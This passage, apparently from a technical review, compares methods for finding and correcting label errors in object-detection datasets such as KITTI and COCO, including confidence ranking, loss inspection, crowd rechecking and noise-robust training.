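Ranking unmatched detections by confidence did best on every dataset. On KITTI it had a precision of 57% and a recall of 62%, so for every 1,000 errors in the dataset, a reviewer would find about 620 of them by checking about 1,100 boxes. Checking every unmatched detection would find almost all the errors, but the reviewer would have to check about 56,000 boxes. On Cityscapes, a reviewer using the best cut-off would check about 1,560 boxes to find 440 of every 1,000 errors.

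These figures are somewhat better than a team with a new dataset could expect, because the team can't choose the best cut-off without already knowing the errors. The KITTI result also includes many objects in "don't care" regions, and a team that accepts such regions would count those objects as false alarms.

### Why didn't success on artificial errors carry over?

Schubert and colleagues had found the opposite ranking in their own test, in which they altered 20% of the labels in BDD100k, a driving dataset. Loss inspection reached an F1 of 56.6%, compared with 31.1% for confidence. Several differences between the two tests probably contributed to the reversal.

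The simulation contained equal numbers of missing boxes, bogus boxes, wrong classes and shifted boxes. In the 2026 benchmark, missing boxes make up 62% to 73% of the errors, depending on the dataset. Loss inspection ranks every kind of error in one list, and missing objects can end up far down it. When Schubert and colleagues applied it to the real COCO labels, the 200 highest-scoring proposals contained 50 errors, only one of which was a missing object. When they kept only proposals that barely overlapped an existing label, the top 200 contained 125 missing objects. In Pascal VOC, the same filter raised the number of missing objects in the top 200 from 0 to 175.

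The 2026 confidence ranking applies a similar filter from the start. The simulation's confidence ranking did not, so it also listed detections that matched correct labels and was therefore easier to beat. The 2026 benchmark has no category for bogus boxes, so if an error finder correctly flagged one, the benchmark would usually count it as a false alarm.

The F1 of 56.6% for loss inspection came from a detector trained on clean labels, which a team that suspects its dataset usually doesn't have. When the training labels had the same 20% error rate as the test labels, the F1 fell to 36.0%, close to the 31.7% for confidence.

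Schubert and colleagues prove that loss separates wrong labels from correct ones if classes are swapped at random and not too often. With ten classes and 20% random errors, an ideal model gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and each wrong class about 0.02. Correct labels then have a loss of 0.2 and wrong ones 3.8, so the wrong ones are easy to find. Real errors are less random. For example, annotators might skip so many distant people at night that the detector gives such a person a score of only 0.4. A correct label then has a loss of 0.9 and a missing one 0.5, so the correct label looks more likely to be wrong.

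MetaDetect may have a similar weakness. If trained on labels that omit most small, distant people, it learns that detections of such people rarely match a label and ranks them low. This would explain why it found only 16% of the errors in KITTI, although half of the boxes it flagged were real errors. Penquitt and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The comparison is not entirely even. Loss inspection needs a two-stage detector, so it ran on Cascade R-CNN, while the other methods used Grounding DINO, which had not learned the datasets' omissions. This difference may account for some of loss inspection's poor result, but it can't explain why ObjectLab and MetaDetect also did worse than plain confidence.

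ObjectLab can still be useful for checking classes. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* measured how often it ranked a random error as more suspicious than a random correct label. For wrong classes, the rate was 85% on both COCO and the driving dataset Waymo. For missing boxes, it was only 52% on COCO and 56% on Waymo, where guessing would give 50%.

### Rechecking KITTI's pedestrians

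After software flags a suspicious label, a person still has to decide whether it is wrong. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* describes a project called Rechecked, which passed software's suggestions to crowd workers as short questions about one highlighted box at a time.

To measure what the software missed, the researchers also had people search 1,497 KITTI images from scratch. They collected an average of 48 answers per box. In a sample of 200 images, the resulting reference set seemed to be missing about 0.5% of pedestrians.

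The original labels contained 896 pedestrians. The new labels revealed 97 missing people and 109 with inaccurate boxes. These counts include only people at least 25 pixels tall, outside "don't care" regions, and with a "pedestrian" probability of at least 0.8. Dividing these 206 errors by the sum of the errors and the original labels gives the paper's figure of at least 18%. Without those restrictions, there were 862 errors, or 49%. Raising the minimum height from 25 to 40 pixels leaves 129 errors, or 13%, so 18% is not quite a minimum.

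The table shows how much work each task took.

| Task | Answers or boxes combined | Seconds per box |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a box directly | 1 | 44 |
| Mark a point, then draw boxes around it | 3 | 93 |
| Ask whether it is a pedestrian | 11 | 38 |
| Ask whether it is human and what it is doing | 22 | 57 |
| Ask both, with extra answers for unclear cases | 33 on average | 78 |

A box a person draws also needs a class check, so it takes at least 82 seconds, compared with 38 for a box software proposes. Most of the software-based methods found 150 to 200 errors in no more time than the fastest manual method took.

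The software's suggestions missed many errors. In one comparison, the detections of YOLOX, a one-stage detector, covered 186 of the 330 errors, and those of Cascade R-CNN covered 260. Even a perfect ranking would therefore have missed 44% of the errors with YOLOX and 21% with Cascade R-CNN. Under less restrictive conditions, such as no minimum height, up to 66% went undetected. Hiring more reviewers would not help, because they see only what the detector proposes.

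Poor checking can make a dataset worse. The cheapest check, a single question answered 11 times, introduced several hundred new errors, and the researchers conclude that low-quality labelling adds more errors than it removes. Chance explains part of this. Suppose 90% of annotators would call a figure a pedestrian, and the team accepts that label if more than 80% of the votes agree. The figure has a 9% chance of falling below the cut-off with 11 votes and a 4% chance with 33. Some of the new errors are therefore borderline figures that crossed the cut-off by chance, which is less serious than deleting an obvious person. A team can limit the damage by changing an existing label only after a clear vote and putting an ignore region around anything that remains undecided.

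### Can software make the corrections itself?

*Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* introduced CLOD, a method that finds label errors and can suggest corrections. It groups overlapping labels and predictions. A group with only predictions suggests a missing label, and a group with only labels suggests a box that shouldn't be there. If a label and a prediction in the same group have different classes, the label's class may be wrong. If their classes match, the label's box may be in the wrong position.

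Automatically applying the most confident 20% of the suggested label changes raised Faster R-CNN's mAP from 31.6 to 36.6 on COCO and from 31.0 to 45.2 on Waymo. These gains are weak evidence of better labels, because the researchers also changed the validation labels. Faster R-CNN had produced the suggestions, so its score rose partly because it was being tested against its own predictions.

The number of boxes is another warning sign. CLOD's corrections increased COCO's training labels from 860,000 boxes to 3.9 million, whereas Sama-COCO, a re-annotation by people who were looking for omissions, has 1.07 million. On large objects, where omissions are rarer, the detector's score fell from 40.0 to 35.9. It would be safer to treat such corrections as suggestions for a person to accept or reject.

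### How much of a labelling budget should go to review?

In *Deep Active Learning with Noisy Oracle in Object Detection*, Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues tested how to divide a fixed budget between checking old labels and buying new ones. They used active learning, in which a team labels a batch of images, trains the detector and then chooses the next batch. Their main dataset consists of handwritten letters pasted into COCO photographs.

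Labelling a box and reviewing a suspicious label each used one unit of the budget. The simulated annotators missed 10% of objects and gave another 10% the wrong class, while reviewers made mistakes 5% of the time. The software ranked unmatched detections by confidence to find missing boxes, and ranked labels by class loss to find wrong classes. The table shows mAP@50 when the team chose new images at random.

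| Detector | Budget spent | No review | 20% spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 2,000 | 69.0 | 72.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4,000 | 77.4 | 80.9 |
| RetinaNet | 2,000 | 68.4 | 72.9 |
| RetinaNet | 4,000 | 78.0 | 80.4 |

The largest gain was about 4.5 points. Spending 10% on review worked about as well as 20%, while 30% was no better than labelling more images, and 40% was worse than no review. Reviewing randomly chosen labels was also worse than no review, because most checks found nothing wrong.

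The method depended on accurate suggestions. About 90% or more of the objects the software flagged as missing really were missing. On real errors in the 2026 benchmark, a similar ranking had a precision of 28% to 57%. Finding one omission takes an average of 1.1 reviews at 90% precision, but 2.6 at COCO's 38%. With real errors, the best share of the budget to spend on review may therefore be below 20%. The assumption that reviewing takes as long as labelling is more realistic, since the quickest check in Rechecked took 38 seconds and drawing a box took 44.

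The gain from review may also shrink as a dataset grows. Trained on all 20,000 images, Faster R-CNN scored 91.2 with clean labels and 89.4 with labels containing both kinds of error, so perfect review could have raised the score by only about 2 points. Review remains more useful for systematic omissions, because more data can't average them out.

### Training methods that tolerate errors

A team can also leave the dataset alone and change how the detector learns from it. Most of these methods give less weight to a label when it conflicts with what the network has learned from similar examples. This works if most of the similar examples have correct labels.

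#### Robust losses

Cross-entropy, the usual class loss, grows without limit as the predicted probability of the annotated class approaches zero. A few wrong labels can therefore have a large influence. A robust loss limits that influence, for example by using 1 minus the probability of the annotated class. If annotators labelled 70 of 100 similar figures as pedestrians and the model gives each figure a score s, the average loss is

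0.7(1 − s) + 0.3s = 0.7 − 0.4s

which is lowest at s = 1. Cross-entropy would give a score of 0.7, so the robust loss removes the effect of the 30 missing labels. But if annotators had labelled only 42 of the figures, the best score under the robust loss would be 0, compared with 0.42 under cross-entropy. The majority wins completely, whether or not it is right.

Chan and colleagues tested focal loss, which some researchers use for noisy labels, although its designers had a different purpose. It multiplies cross-entropy by a constant and by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigns to the annotated class. The second factor reduces the loss to 1% when p = 0.9 but only to 81% when p = 0.1. Focal loss therefore concentrates training on difficult examples, including mislabelled ones.

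Focal loss worked better at high error rates than at low ones. With missing labels, it reduced false alarms, but the detector also found fewer objects. On traffic images without added errors, it lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 34.6 to 30.6, so a team that doesn't know its dataset's error rate could lose more accuracy than it gains.

#### Correcting for known error rates

Noise-transition correction uses a table of how often each true class receives each label. During training, the software converts the network's predictions into the labels that annotators would probably have given, and compares those with the actual labels. With two classes, this amounts to reversing the formula for the learned probability:

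p = (learned probability − r0) / (1 − r1 − r0)

If 30% of pedestrians are unlabelled, as in the earlier example of the dark blurs, a learned score of 0.42 becomes 0.6, above a threshold of 0.5.

How much the correction helps depends on which miss rate it uses. In the earlier hypothetical dataset, annotators missed 4.4% of all pedestrians but half of the distant ones at night, which lowered the detector's score for that group from 0.80 to 0.40. Correcting with the overall rate raises the score only to 0.42, so the detector still misses these pedestrians, while correcting with the group's own rate restores it to 0.80.

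A network can also learn the table in an extra layer. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* describes one such design, which was made for classification and assumes a particular pattern of errors. The arithmetic shows what this kind of correction could achieve in detection, but measured gains on real detection datasets would be stronger evidence.

#### Paired networks

Co-teaching trains two networks at once. In each batch, each network selects the examples on which its own loss is low, and the other network trains on them. Examples with a high loss are likely to have wrong labels, so neither network trains on them. The networks start from different random parameters and make different mistakes, so each is less likely to keep reinforcing its own errors.

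Li and colleagues adapted co-teaching to object detection in 2020 by giving Faster R-CNN two classification heads. They compared it with their own method, which corrects boxes and classes during training. The table shows mAP@50.

| Training labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Box and class correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, no added errors | 78.2 | 78.3 | 80.1 |
| Pascal VOC, 40% wrong classes | 69.3 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
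| Pascal VOC, 40% wrong classes and moved boxes | 50.0 | 55.8 | 69.1 |
| COCO, 40% wrong classes and moved boxes | 29.7 | 35.9 | 47.4 |
| COCO images labelled by a weak detector | 41.5 | 41.4 | 46.5 |

Co-teaching improved results by about 5 points when 40% of the class labels were wrong, but it gave no improvement with the weak detector's labels. A likely reason is that a detector makes consistent mistakes, which a new network learns easily. The wrong labels then have a low loss, so co-teaching doesn't filter them out.

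#### Box refinement

Li and colleagues first correct each box without using its class label. They assume that if a box fits an object well, the model's two classification heads will predict the same class and neither will predict background. The software shifts the box in the direction that reduces the disagreement and the background scores. If both heads give background a score above 90%, it discards the box.

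This step alone raised the score from 59.3 to 67.8 on Pascal VOC with boxes moved by up to 40% of their width or height. It can fail when a loose box contains several objects of the same class, such as a group of pedestrians.

Another approach is to train a separate network to repair boxes before training the detector on them. In *A Novel Benchmark for Refinement of Noisy Localization Labels in Autolabeled Datasets*, Bär, Uhrig and colleagues moved the edges of boxes in Pascal VOC by up to a quarter of the object's width or height. They trained a network to move the edges back, then trained a detector on the repaired boxes. At an IoU threshold of 0.8, this raised mAP by up to 34.2 points compared with training on the damaged boxes.

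Some of this gain may come from the setup, because the repair network had learned from the correct boxes for the same training images it later repaired. It also worked on unseen validation images, raising the average IoU with the correct boxes by up to 13.9 points. But it did not improve boxes whose edges had moved by less than a tenth of the object's size, and it made boxes that were already correct slightly worse. The network is therefore better suited to rough automatic labels than to careful human ones.

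Chan and colleagues tested a related method, OA-MIL, which searches for a better box near each noisy one. It handled wrong classes and badly drawn boxes fairly well but was ineffective against missing and extra boxes.

#### Soft-label training

Li and colleagues create soft labels during training by averaging the original label with the predictions of both heads. Suppose an annotator labelled a pedestrian as a cyclist, and both heads give probabilities of 0.9 for pedestrian and 0.1 for cyclist. The averages are

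pedestrian = (0 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6

cyclist = (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4

The software then sharpens these values by raising each to the power of 2.5 and rescaling them, which gives 0.73 for pedestrian and 0.27 for cyclist. The detector now learns mostly from the correct class.

Li and colleagues report a 1.9-point gain on Pascal VOC with no errors added, and they attribute most of it to soft labels. One reason is that a box around a bicycle may also contain the person in front of it, and a soft label can reflect both.

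Soft labels from human votes have helped less so far. In preliminary experiments, Penquitt and colleagues found that these labels slightly improved how well the detector's probabilities matched people's uncertainty. They attribute the small gain to loss functions designed for a single correct class.

#### Ensembles

Chan and colleagues trained two versions of YOLOv3 and one Faster R-CNN on the same faulty labels and kept a box if most of the detectors predicted it. One-stage and two-stage detectors tend to make different mistakes, so a vote can remove errors that only one detector makes. The mixed ensemble scored on average 34% higher than the individual detectors on OPD, a safety-weighted metric.

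A team that already uses the best single detector should expect a smaller gain, because the average includes the weaker detectors. On simulated street scenes, the ensemble scored below Faster R-CNN alone, since the two YOLOv3 detectors were much worse and could outvote it. Running three detectors also takes more memory and computing time, which a car may not have.

The voting rule also affects safety, because a majority vote drops a pedestrian whom only one detector finds. Keeping every box that any detector predicts would preserve that detection but cause more false alarms. An emergency braking system might need the more inclusive rule, at least for people directly ahead.

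### Which errors remain?

Systematic omissions are the hardest errors to fix. When annotators skip most people of a certain kind, training methods that favor the majority of labels reinforce the mistake. Co-teaching could even discard the few correct boxes, because they conflict with the other labels and have a high loss. Box refinement only adjusts existing boxes, so it can't add missing ones, and the members of an ensemble all learn from the same omissions.

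A detector trained on other data can find some of these people, which is probably why Grounding DINO's unmatched detections were such a good guide to the omissions in KITTI. But it may miss people who are dark, distant or half hidden, as the original annotators did.

Consistent box errors are also hard to correct, because the labels match each other and the detector's output, so nothing looks suspicious. An error finder cannot detect that the annotation rules should have included construction workers.

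A team usually needs a small trusted set of images that people have labelled with special care. Even methods described as needing no clean labels often depend on one. Li and colleagues trained only on noisy labels, but they chose their settings by testing on clean labels for 10% of the training data. Bär and colleagues needed correct boxes to train their repair network, and noise-transition correction requires measured error rates. A team can also use a trusted set to check whether a corrected dataset produces a better detector or only one that agrees with the corrections.

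The set can be small if it concentrates on the right objects. A team needs roughly 100 distant people at night to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, how often annotators missed such people. Finding, boxing and classifying them would take a little over six hours at the speeds of Rechecked's most careful procedure, or longer if they are rare in the images. Annotators should search these images, like test images, without seeing a detector's suggestions.
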